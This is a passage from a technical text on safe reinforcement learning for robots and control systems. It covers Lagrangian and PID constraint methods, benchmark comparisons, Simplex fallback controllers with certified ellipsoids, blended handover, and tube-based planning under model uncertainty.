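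Many of these benchmarks descend from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. The fit is imperfect because the budget applies to one policy, while a learner passes through many policies during training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), therefore set the stricter goal of keeping every policy during training within the budget, although an untrained policy may already exceed it.

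### A price that rises and falls

The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in a single objective,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is again a price, this time on each unit of cost. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin recalculate theirs from the current state at every moment, whereas this one is what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a learned price, a single number that changes once per batch of episodes. Each round of learning has four steps:

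1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs to estimate J_c.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + K(J_c − d)), where K is a step size.
3. Update two critics, one for reward and one for cost.
4. Change the actor to favour actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c, where A_r and A_c are the amounts by which an action raises expected reward and expected cost above the policy's average.

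Suppose λ is 0.5, the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 25, and the batch averages 60 steps outside the box. The new multiplier is

0.5 + 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.85.

One such rise can change which policy the learner chooses. For example, a bold policy might earn a reward of 100 and spend 60 steps outside, while a cautious one earns 75 and spends 20 steps outside. With a penalty of λ = 0.5 per step outside, their net scores are 70 and 65, so the learner chooses the bold policy. At 0.85, the scores are 49 and 58, so it switches to the cautious one. That policy is under budget, so λ now falls by 0.05 per round. After five rounds λ reaches 0.6, and the bold policy scores higher again.

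From then on, the learner repeats a cycle of one bold round and seven cautious ones. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 25, but each bold round is 35 over budget. The best solution to this small problem is to choose a policy at random for each episode, picking the bold one with probability 1/8. This earns 78 on average and meets the budget, even though about one episode in eight contains 60 steps outside the box.

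### Why the cost overshoots

A neural network changes gradually, so a real learner responds to a change in the multiplier λ with a delay. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier update is integral control in control engineering terms, because λ adds up all the past excess cost. It keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to 25. The actor then keeps reducing the cost and gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. By the time λ has fallen far enough, the cost is rising again.

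A simple model reproduces the swings. Let C be the cost and λ* the price at which it would hold steady, and suppose that the cost falls at the rate b(λ − λ*). Since dλ/dt = K(C − d), differentiating once more gives

d²C/dt² = −bK(C − d),

which is the equation of a mass on a spring without friction. The cost swings around the budget for ever, and the multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag while training a simulated four-legged robot, and they found overshoot or slowly settling oscillations in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

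A multiplier λ that starts at zero increases only when the cost exceeds the budget. In the example with two policies, the right value of λ is 0.625, so with a step size of 0.01, the excesses must add up to 62.5 before λ reaches it. If each batch contains 20 episodes, that amounts to 1,250 more steps outside the box than the budget allows.

A larger step size shortens this phase and shrinks the oscillations. But when Stooke and colleagues made it very large, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the final reward fell. Their remedy was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller for the multiplier:

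λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D D).

I is the running sum of the excess, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. In the spring model, the proportional term adds −bK_P dC/dt to the right-hand side, which acts as friction. The derivative term can raise the penalty on cost while the cost is rising but still within its limit. In the experiments, proportional control damped most of the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of step sizes, and the derivative term removed the overshoot on a task with the four-legged robot.

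Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID settings that work on one task often fail on another. They add a running estimate of the disturbance that the changing policy causes, and replace the fixed budget with a temporary one that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly. At one of their settings, the budget for a policy with a steady cost of 60 would be 51 after 10 time units and 26 after 50.

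With the ordinary multiplier, PPO was over budget for 68% of training on a task where a simulated car pushes an object, and for 81% on one where a racing car drives to goals. PID control reduced these shares to 62% and 72%. The new method reduced them to 42% and 47%, which still left the learner over budget for nearly half of its training.

If the policy's reward and cost are fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier λ, so the exact best response is either zero or the largest value allowed. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead use an objective for which a numerical search can find intermediate values. Their learner met its average-cost budget in all six settings they tested.

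A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state. A neural network can learn a separate multiplier for each state, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this makes the oscillations worse, partly because raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states. The paper's proposed fix includes immediate feedback that compensates for the multiplier's delay.

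### Trust regions and penalties

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost budget directly at each update instead of carrying a penalty weight over from the last one. Each update considers only a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones, because the learner can still estimate their reward and cost from the data it has just collected. CPO picks the policy in this region with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the budget. If none does, it ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. In theory, this nearly satisfies the constraint at every update. However, Stooke and colleagues note that the simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better in Ray and colleagues' comparison on Safety Gym.

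FOCOPS, from 2020, solves almost the same problem with less computation. CRPO, from 2021, improves the reward when the estimated cost is within its limit and reduces the cost otherwise.

Penalty methods such as P3O subtract an amount that grows with the excess over the budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that most such penalties start only once the policy is over budget, so nothing discourages it from approaching the limit. If x is the estimated excess, their penalty is proportional to x above the budget and to

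α(e^(x/α) − 1)

below it. With α = 1, its slope is 1 at the budget, 0.37 one unit below and less than 0.01 five units below. The learner therefore still gains a little from cutting the cost when it is just within budget, but almost nothing from becoming far more cautious than necessary.

### Seven methods on eight tasks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven constrained methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times on each task at each level, for 500 million steps per run, and averaged the final policy's cost over 128 episodes. A method met the budget if its average cost was below 25. The study took two weeks on their simulator, which runs on a graphics processor. They estimate that it would have taken close to a year on the older Safety-Gymnasium benchmark.

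The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level. The third column shows how many times each method earned the highest reward among the methods within budget. The last column shows results for the hardest level of Point Circle, a task with a boundary.

| Method | Within budget | Best safe reward | Point Circle: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 54 / 18.7 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 58 / 24.0 |
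| PPO with PID multiplier | 79% | 1 | 40 / 21.6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 61 / 27.5 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 67 / 25.3 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 50% | 1 | 81 / 38.1 |
| PPO with state augmentation | 25% | 1 | 123 / 96.8 |
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 2 | 128 / 99.4 |

The percentages make some of the differences look larger than they are. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget once, with an average cost of 25.3. The PID version exceeded it five times, but never by more than 1.5. When the state-augmentation method exceeded the budget, its average cost was between 35 and 481. This method adds the remaining safety budget to the state that the policy observes, and penalises the policy when the budget runs out. Three of its six successes were on tasks where PPO also stayed within budget without any constraint. Its result depends heavily on the rate at which it discounts the budget. On three tasks, a higher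 value brought its costs well below 25, but two of the resulting policies had negative returns.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. P3O and FOCOPS most often had the highest safe reward, while PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget most reliably but often earned little. The reward ranking is less settled than it appears in the table, because it depends on settings unrelated to safety, such as the limit on how far a single update can change the policy. Tightening that limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on an object-pushing task from 25 to 81, well above that of FOCOPS, and left the cost almost unchanged.

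Of the eight tasks, Point Circle has the safe region closest to a rectangle. A small round robot earns reward for circling a fixed point quickly at a set radius, but the boundary of its arena cuts across the circle. The easiest level limits only one coordinate, to ±1.125. The harder levels limit both, to ±1.05 and then ±0.975, and add one or two obstacles.

In a sample episode on the hardest level, the unconstrained robot circled outside the boundary for all 1,000 steps, yet PPO's average cost was only 99. Each step outside therefore seems to add about 0.1 to the cost instead of 1. A circular path of radius 1.5 would fit the figures for all three levels. It would lie entirely outside the square boundaries of the two harder levels. On the easiest level, it would be beyond the limits 46% of the time, giving a cost of 46, close to the measured 45. If this reading is right, a budget of 25 allowed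 about 250 steps outside the boundary, a quarter of the episode.

On the two easier levels, the fixed penalty achieved higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian (104 against 90, and 83 against 65) with less than half the cost. On the hardest level, the same penalty was too weak and the cost rose to 38, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusted its penalty and kept the cost within the limit.

### Overshoot during training

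Tomilin and colleagues also measured cumulative violation, because final costs do not reflect violations earlier in training. This measure is the average of max(C − d, 0) over all of training, divided by d. A learner with a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards scores 0.1 × 50/25 = 0.2. Costs below budget do not offset the excess at other times, so the cycle of one bold and seven cautious rounds scores 0.175 even though its average cost is exactly on budget.

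They report this measure for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. The PID multiplier had a lower cumulative violation than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either went over budget. On Point Circle and the pushing task, all four methods went noticeably over budget because the robot first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

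Final cost differed most from cost during training on a task where a humanoid robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit. P3O's final cost was 19, within budget, but its average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself. A run of 500 million steps contains at least 250,000 episodes, so the total excess was more than 6 million units of cost. Of the four algorithms, only FOCOPS did not go over budget, but its robot barely learned to walk.

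Even a score of zero allows many violations. If each step outside the box costs 1, a learner that uses its full budget of 25 in each of 500,000 1,000-step episodes spends 12.5 million steps outside.

### Aiming for zero cost

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive budget is the wrong goal when any violation could be catastrophic, such as a robot hitting a person. Setting the budget to zero in an existing method causes new problems. The excess J_c − 0 can never be negative, so a Lagrange multiplier can never fall, and the result depends on its initial value. CPO tends to get stuck in the mode where it ignores reward.

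Wagner and colleagues illustrate the trap with a two-decision task. At the start, one action leads to a state where a safe action earns a reward and an unsafe one can incur a cost. The best policy enters that state and always acts safely. If the initial policy sometimes chooses the unsafe action, CPO never raises the probability of entering the state, because avoiding it reduces the cost sooner.

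SB-TRPO requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. If c* is the lowest cost within the trust region around the current policy π_k, the new policy must

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*),

and stay within the trust region. Wagner and colleagues set the safety bias β to 0.75. If the current cost is 60 and the lowest cost in reach is 40, the new cost may be at most 45, and the learner can use the remaining freedom to improve its reward. With β = 1, the rule is the same as CPO with a zero budget.

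The practical version mixes the step that would most improve reward with the step that would most reduce cost. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 10, the cost step would lower it by 20, and the rule requires a reduction of 15. The weight on the cost step is then (10 + 15)/(10 + 20), or about 0.83. For tasks with finitely many states and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest possible value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value available at that cost. The neural-network version has a weaker guarantee of improvement, which applies to sufficiently small steps.

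They compared it with ten other methods, all with a budget of zero, on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They measured the share of episodes without a violation and a safe reward in which unsafe episodes earn nothing. The table shows five of the methods on two tasks: Car Circle, where a car must circle within boundaries, and Point Goal, where a robot must reach a goal among hazards.

| Method | Car Circle: safe episodes / safe reward | Point Goal: safe episodes / safe reward |
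|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% / 7.5 | 68% / 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 96% / 8.1 | 34% / 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% / 7.5 | 47% / 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% / 11 | 79% / 0.09 |
| CPO | 99% / 0.96 | 86% / −1.3 |

SB-TRPO achieved the best balance, although FOCOPS came close on Car Circle. But almost a third of SB-TRPO's episodes on Point Goal contained a violation. Its average cost there was 18, so the same policy would have counted as safe under the usual budget of 25.

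Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the other methods a budget of 15. CPO's share of safe episodes then fell from 99% to 0.1% on a swimming task with a speed limit, and from 99% to 54% on Car Circle. They conclude that the looser limit reduced safety on the easier tasks without substantially improving reward. TRPO-Lagrangian's results on Car Circle fit this conclusion, since its safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8, but CPO's safe reward there rose from 0.96 to 8.3.

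On Car Circle, some SB-TRPO policies that had reached almost zero cost later began crossing the boundary again for a while. The cost is zero everywhere inside the boundary, so it doesn't show how near the boundary is. Once violations stop, the updates follow the reward alone, and the reward is highest along the outer edge of the circle. A barrier function avoids this because its value changes before the state reaches the boundary.

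SB-TRPO does not address safety during training. Wagner and colleagues assume the learner makes its mistakes in a simulator or another controlled setting, and they recommend additional safeguards for the finished policy.

### What the designer can leave out

Constrained reinforcement learning is a strong option when the designer knows the limits but little about the machine. It needs no equations of motion, no barrier function of the right relative degree and no fallback controller. Tomilin and colleagues used it to train a humanoid with 17 control inputs and 376 observed quantities, whereas calculating a recoverable set exactly becomes impractical beyond about four state variables.

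One cost signal can also cover all the limits, as it did for the Lagrangian baselines in Kushwaha and Biron's 3D quadrotor tests. In Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the same algorithms handled limits on position, speed, height and foot contact.

The cost critic can learn which states are unrecoverable. For example, at position 0.9 with speed 0.8, the mass is inside the unit box but cannot stop in time. The immediate cost is zero, but even with full braking and the fastest possible return, the mass will spend 1.33 seconds outside, or about 66 steps of 0.02 seconds. An accurate cost critic therefore gives this state an undiscounted value of at least 66. The recoverable set is exactly the set of states from which the lowest achievable cost is zero, so a learner with enough experience would brake early without being given a formula for stopping distance.

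That experience takes a long time to collect outside a simulator. Tomilin and colleagues used 500 million steps for each run. At 0.008 seconds per step, a real version of the point robot would have to move continuously for 46 days. The humanoid's steps are longer, so the same number would take 87 days, not counting time spent picking it up after falls.

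## Handing control to a certified fallback controller: a cart-pole trained on hardware

If a controller learns its limits by exceeding them, someone has to reset the machine after every fall. Engineers often already have a simple controller that keeps the machine upright, even if it does the task badly. The learning controller can experiment in the middle of the safe region as long as the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture.

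### A simple controller that guards a complex one

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade control software while the system is running, and applies it to a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a fast one too complicated to verify and a slow one that engineers have verified. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, then checks whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

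There may be no way to tell whether a control command is correct, so Sha's monitor checks the state the command would lead to. It allows the command if the simple controller could still stabilise the machine from that state. The Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Its normal control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could take over.

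*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same three components to learned controllers: a safe controller, a high-performance controller with no guarantee, and a monitor that decides which one acts. The safety argument depends only on the safe controller and the monitor, so it holds from the start of training, when the learned controller performs worst.

### Computing the fallback controller and its ellipsoid

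The designer needs a controller and a set that the controller is known to keep forward invariant. The usual choice is linear feedback, u = Fx, with an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the box, where x is the state measured from a resting point and F and P are constant matrices.

The ellipse that Hobbs and colleagues used for the double integrator is an example. It is invariant because, under the fallback law u = −p − v, the quantity 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v² changes at the rate

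−0.2p² − 2v²,

which is never positive.

For larger machines, a computer can find F and P together by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. The unknowns are Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ. The program maximises the volume of the ellipsoid, which is proportional to the square root of det Q, under three conditions:

- The ellipsoid fits inside the box.
- The command Fx respects the actuator's limits everywhere in the ellipsoid.
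- Under that command, xᵀPx shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

The solver finishes before the machine starts. While the machine runs, the monitor only calculates xᵀPx, and the fallback controller only multiplies the state by F.

The second condition can make the ellipse much smaller. At the edge of the double integrator's ellipse, the command −p − v reaches 1.27. If the actuator can supply only 1, an ellipse of this shape must shrink from 69% of the box to 43% to meet the condition.

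### What an ellipsoid leaves out

Even the largest ellipsoid in a box misses the corners, and a box with many dimensions consists mostly of corners. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2025), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, measure this loss by dividing the ellipsoid's volume,

π^(n/2) √(det Q) / Γ(n/2 + 1),

by the volume of the box, where n is the number of state variables and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The best possible values follow from an ellipsoid that touches every face.

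| State variables | Largest share of the box | How far all variables can go at once, as a share of their limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 71% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 6 | 8% | 41% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 29% |

The last column better shows what the machine can do. One variable can reach its limit if the others are zero, but a quadrotor with all twelve variables at 30% of their limits is outside the ellipsoid. Some of the lost corners are unrecoverable anyway, like the two slivers of the double integrator's box. But these figures are upper bounds, because a real ellipsoid must also meet the conditions on the actuator and the dynamics.

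The switch usually happens before the state reaches the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor calculates the margin 1 − xᵀPx, which is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge, and hands control to the fallback controller when the margin falls to a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the learner half of the ellipsoid's volume in two dimensions, a quarter in four and 1/64 in twelve.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that Simplex kept within the required 0.9 metres of its path. On one path the learned controller could stay in charge, and the robot's average speed was nearly the same as without Simplex. On a square path the monitor had to switch to the fallback controller, which then had to stay in charge for a dwell time of 12.45 seconds. The certified region was small, and a larger one would have kept the learned controller active for longer.

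*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks safety while the system runs, so the fallback controller doesn't have to be certified in advance. This allows controllers that are hard to verify beforehand, such as model predictive control.

### Blending instead of switching

Switching can also make the learned controller worse. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) found that pairing a learned controller with a safety controller could significantly degrade performance, and proposed fine-tuning the learned controller to imitate the safety controller's interventions. During an intervention, the machine executes the fallback action whatever the learner proposes, an extreme case of action aliasing.

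Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual handover. Their method, AutoSafe, carries out the mixture

u = (1 − w)u_L + w u_F,

where u_L is the learner's action and u_F = Fx is the fallback action. If both respect the actuator's upper and lower limits, so does any mixture of them. The weight is

w = (e^(k(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^k − 1),

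where m is the margin, rescaled to be 0 at the switching threshold, and k is a positive number called the sharpness. The weight is 0 at the centre and 1 at the threshold.

For example, at a margin of 0.3 and a sharpness of 5, the weight is

(e^3.5 − 1) / (e^5 − 1) = 32.1/147.4 = 0.22.

The learner still supplies 78% of the command. Mixing also reduces the random variation the learner adds to its actions to explore. The variance is multiplied by (1 − w)², which leaves about 61% of its original value, so the machine explores less as it nears the edge.

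| Margin m | Weight, k = 1 | Weight, k = 5 | Weight, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The critic evaluates the mixed action, and the actor's gradient is computed through the mixture. When the fallback controller has a weight of 0.22, changing the actor's proposal by 1 changes the executed action by 0.78, so the gradient still gives the direction in which to adjust the proposal. The gradient vanishes only at the threshold.

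Cao and colleagues derive the general shape of the weight from a limit on risk. Suppose the learner's proposals have an average margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the fallback action has a margin of 0.4, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of a negative margin. If the margins are normally distributed, 5% of the learner's proposals fall below 0.1 − 1.645 × 0.2 = −0.23. The smallest sufficient weight is then

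w = 0.23 / (0.4 + 0.23) = 0.36.

While running, AutoSafe uses the exponential formula instead of calculating this, because estimates of the spread can be unreliable during learning. The formula's value also rises as the margin shrinks, but it does not guarantee any particular probability.

An extra output of the actor network sets the sharpness between 1 and 25, and training adjusts it to improve the same objective as the actor's actions. In this respect AutoSafe resembles AdaLam, one of the methods Cao and colleagues compare it with. AdaLam follows *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024), which also combines a learned policy with a safe one. AdaLam's training can reduce the safe policy's weight to zero in any state if that seems to improve the objective. Training in AutoSafe can delay the handover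 but cannot prevent it, because the fallback controller's weight is 1 at the threshold for every sharpness.

### The hard trigger at the edge

As a backup to the formula, the monitor sets the weight to 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, so the machine carries out only the fallback action. At the edge of the ellipsoid, that action does not let xᵀPx increase, which is all that Nagumo's test for forward invariance requires. The guarantee therefore comes from the certified controller and does not depend on how the learner behaves further inside. Pordal and colleagues use the same argument for a simpler weight, which rises linearly and reaches 1 when xᵀPx is 0.9.

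The argument assumes that the controller reacts continuously. With a digital controller, the state can be inside the ellipsoid at one step and outside it at the next. In the double integrator's ellipse, a learner at full acceleration can reduce the margin by almost 0.06 in one 0.02-second step. At a margin of 0.05, a blended controller with a sharpness of 1 leaves the learner only 8% of the command, but one with a sharpness of 25 leaves it 71%. Setting the threshold above zero provides a buffer. Sha's monitor would also help because it checks the state a command would lead to, whereas the monitor in the AutoSafe experiments checks only the current state.

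### Four simulated tasks

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four tasks, training each method with five random seeds:

- A cart-pole had to balance with the cart at a target 0.1 metres from the centre, staying within 0.5 metres and 45 degrees (200,000 training steps).
- An insulin controller had to regulate a simulated patient's blood glucose (100,000 steps).
- A quadrotor had to reach a point in a bounded space (1 million steps).
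- A four-legged robot had to make a delivery over uneven ground without falling or jumping too high (500,000 steps).

The table gives the average return, followed by the average number of violations.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |
| Simplex | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
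| CBF filter | 448 / 43.8 | −143 / 13.4 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| AdaLam | 474 / 39.8 | −384 / 0 | 89 / 47,150 | 477 / 961 |
| Learned correction to the fallback | 478 / 16.4 | −503 / 47.8 | 0.4 / 1,259 | 1,494 / 523 |
| Lyapunov penalty in the reward | 475 / 19.0 | −196 / 20.2 | 0.1 / 8,391 | 409 / 2,082 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 475 / 99.2 | −193 / 23.6 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
| No protection (SAC) | 479 / 74.4 | −155 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |

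The violation counts appear to be totals over all of training, since the appendix plots them accumulating as training progresses. A method can therefore have a high count and still finish with a safe controller. On the quadrotor, the count is probably of time steps rather than episodes. The Lagrangian method had 262,756 violations in a million steps. If each were a separate episode, episodes would average fewer than four steps, in which time a falling quadrotor drops about 3 centimetres, and it starts 1.5 metres above the floor, its nearest limit.

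AutoSafe had no violations, which is strong evidence that a fallback controller can prevent them during learning, but much weaker evidence against the other approaches. The constrained methods start without a certified controller and have to learn safety from violations. They also trained for at most a million steps, compared with 500 million in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark.

The CBF filter had a more basic flaw in its barrier, which Cao and colleagues defined as the distance to each face. For the cart's right-hand limit, this is h = 0.5 − p, whose rate of change does not depend on the force. The filter's quadratic program therefore contained a condition that no action could influence, which was always met at low speed but left the program with no solution at high speed. The same applies to the pole's angle and to the limits that the appendix lists for the other three tasks. Cao and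 colleagues found that the program often had no solution near the boundary and suggest that tuning might improve it, but tuning the approach rate would not make the condition depend on the force. For the cart-pole, a barrier that includes speed, like those for high relative degree, would. The 43.8 violations are therefore weak evidence of how a properly constructed barrier filter would perform.

Pordal and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a high-order barrier in simulations of a quadrotor whose tilt had to stay within 60 degrees. In the two demanding tests, the barrier filter broke the limit after 0.54 and 1.69 seconds, while the ellipsoid filter kept the tilt below 48 degrees. The ellipsoid filter did better because only its design accounted for the torque limit. The barrier's settings were also very permissive. At a tilt of 29 degrees, they allowed the quadrotor to rotate at about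 15 radians per second, and stopping from that speed would take more than three complete turns at full torque.

### How much the threshold matters

Cao and colleagues also varied the switching threshold. Their stated default is 0, but the quadrotor and four-legged robot results in the table match those for a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation per training run on each of these two tasks. Its return fell to 498 on the quadrotor but rose to 3,485 on the four-legged robot. A designer searching for a good threshold on a real machine could therefore cause violations.

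On the quadrotor, AutoSafe had far higher returns than Simplex at every threshold below 1 (498 to 741, against 14 to 143). On the four-legged robot, AutoSafe's advantage at a threshold of 0.5 was small compared with the variation between seeds. At 0.75, neither method had any violations, and Simplex had the higher return (1,969 against 1,479).

At a threshold of 1, the fallback controller is always in control, so comparing its return with AutoSafe's shows how much learning adds. On the cart-pole, its return was 304. It brings the cart to rest at the centre, 0.1 metres from the target, where the reward is e^(−0.5), or 0.61 per step. Over 500 steps this comes to 303, so the remaining 174 points of AutoSafe's return come from learning to hold the cart at the target. On the glucose task, the fallback controller alone did about as well as AutoSafe.

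### When the fallback controller pulls away from the target

A fallback controller that brings the cart to rest at the centre works against a learner whose target lies elsewhere. To study this, Cao and colleagues trained the cart-pole with targets 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres from the centre, once with AutoSafe and once with hard switching.

With hard switching, the fallback controller intervened less often at first. For the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, this decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's error rose sharply. The actor then stopped improving, and the fallback controller kept intervening. Cao and colleagues attribute this to sudden jumps between the learner's actions and the fallback actions, which make the data hard for the critic to fit.

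AutoSafe learned all three targets, and the average weight on the fallback action fell steadily. The sharpness rose as the target moved further from the centre, so the learner contributed more of the command at any given margin. This adaptation lets AutoSafe use a fallback controller that performs the task badly, but it also moves the handover closer to the edge, where a digital controller has less time to react.

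### Training on a real cart-pole

Cao and colleagues then trained a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, ran AutoSafe 50 times a second, while a remote workstation did the learning and periodically sent it new parameters. The connection did not have to be fast enough for real-time control, because the controller that selected each action ran on the Pi.

In three runs, the cart-pole operated safely while its performance improved and the weight on the fallback action decreased. This supports the claim that a learner can train on hardware while a fallback controller protects it. Three runs are too few to show how rare failures are, because a method that failed in half of all runs would still complete three without failure one time in eight. Cao and colleagues did not train any of the other methods on the hardware.

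They also argue that AutoSafe suits fast machines because it solves no optimisation problem while running. In simulation, choosing an action for the cart-pole took 3.7 milliseconds with AutoSafe and 8.2 with the CBF filter, and both fit into the 20 milliseconds between steps. The four-legged robot has only 5 milliseconds between steps. AutoSafe took 2.8 milliseconds there, but the CBF filter took 8.9, which is too long. However, Kushwaha and Biron solved their filter's quadratic program in under 0.2 milliseconds, so the software probably accounts for much of the difference.

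### Reliance on a prior model

The main limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge is that the fallback controller and the monitor depend on prior knowledge of the machine. They warn that an inaccurate or overly conservative model can restrict exploration and reduce performance. An inaccurate model can also invalidate the safety guarantee. Their description of the machine is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f(x, u),

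where f is unknown, but the calculation of F and P leaves f out. The only allowance for error is the requirement that xᵀPx shrink at each step. If it must fall to 90% of its value, for example, the ellipsoid remains invariant as long as the error in each step is at most about 5% of the ellipsoid's size. Nothing in the procedure establishes that the real error is that small.

Linear feedback often tolerates a fair amount of error. In the double integrator's ellipse, xᵀPx still falls everywhere if the actuator delivers at least 66% of the modeled force. Below that, the state can leave the ellipse under the fallback controller, and the certificate no longer applies. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can likewise change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

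If the designer knows the form of the nonlinearity, the program can use it. Pordal and colleagues do this for a rotating body, whose equations depart from the linear model by an amount that grows with the rotation speed. They found a certified ellipsoid for all 120 combinations of angle and speed limits they tried, but for only 35 when they treated the departure as a disturbance of a fixed worst-case size.

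Moving obstacles are also a problem, because the ellipsoid is computed for fixed limits. In a simulation, Cao and colleagues adjusted the ellipsoid during operation for a cart-pole between two moving obstacles, and the cart reached its target without a violation. They expect harder settings to require a fallback controller or a safe set that adapts online. The certificate would then depend on what is learned about the machine while it runs.

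## Planning under worst-case model error: learning the dynamics without resets

A certified ellipsoid stays the same size however much the learner finds out about the machine. A planner can use new knowledge to go further, as long as it also keeps a record of what the data have not yet settled. It repeats four steps:

1. Keep every model of the dynamics that agrees with the data so far.
2. Predict the motion under each of these models for a proposed plan. Together, the predictions form a tube, which contains the real motion if one of the models is correct.
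3. Accept the plan only if the whole tube stays in the box and ends in a set where a known controller can keep the machine safe.
4. Carry out the accepted plan that promises to teach the most, and use the new data to discard models.

A barrier filter's margin covers the error of one step, whereas a tube bounds the error as it builds up over a whole plan. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues used Gaussian processes to enlarge a safe region from data, and in 2018 Koller and colleagues used them to predict tubes for model predictive control.

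### A tube that narrows

Suppose a position x must stay between −1 and 1, and follows

next x = x + bu + e,

where the disturbance e is never larger than 0.05 in either direction. The designer knows only that the input gain b is between 0.5 and 1.5. Its true value is 1. If x is within 0.2 of the centre, the command u = −x brings it to within 0.15 for every possible b, so this interval is the known safe set.

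The planner evaluates plans that start at the centre, push by u, and then push by −u. The second push cancels the first whatever b is, so every plan ends within 0.1 of the centre. After the first push, the tube runs from 0.5u − 0.05 to 1.5u + 0.05. It stays in the box if u is at most 0.95/1.5, or about 0.63.

Larger pushes give a more precise estimate of b. The disturbance can change the measured movement by up to 0.05 in either direction, so a push of size u leaves a range for b of width 0.1/u. A push of 0.1 might not narrow the initial range at all, because the new range would be just as wide, but a push of 0.63 reduces the width to 0.16. The planner therefore chooses the largest push it can accept.

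If the disturbance happens to be 0.02, the position after the push is 0.653, and b must be between 0.95 and 1.11. The planner can now accept a push of 0.86. If the disturbance is −0.03 this time, the upper end of the range falls to 1.02. (In both cases, an opposite disturbance on the way back returns the position to exactly zero.)

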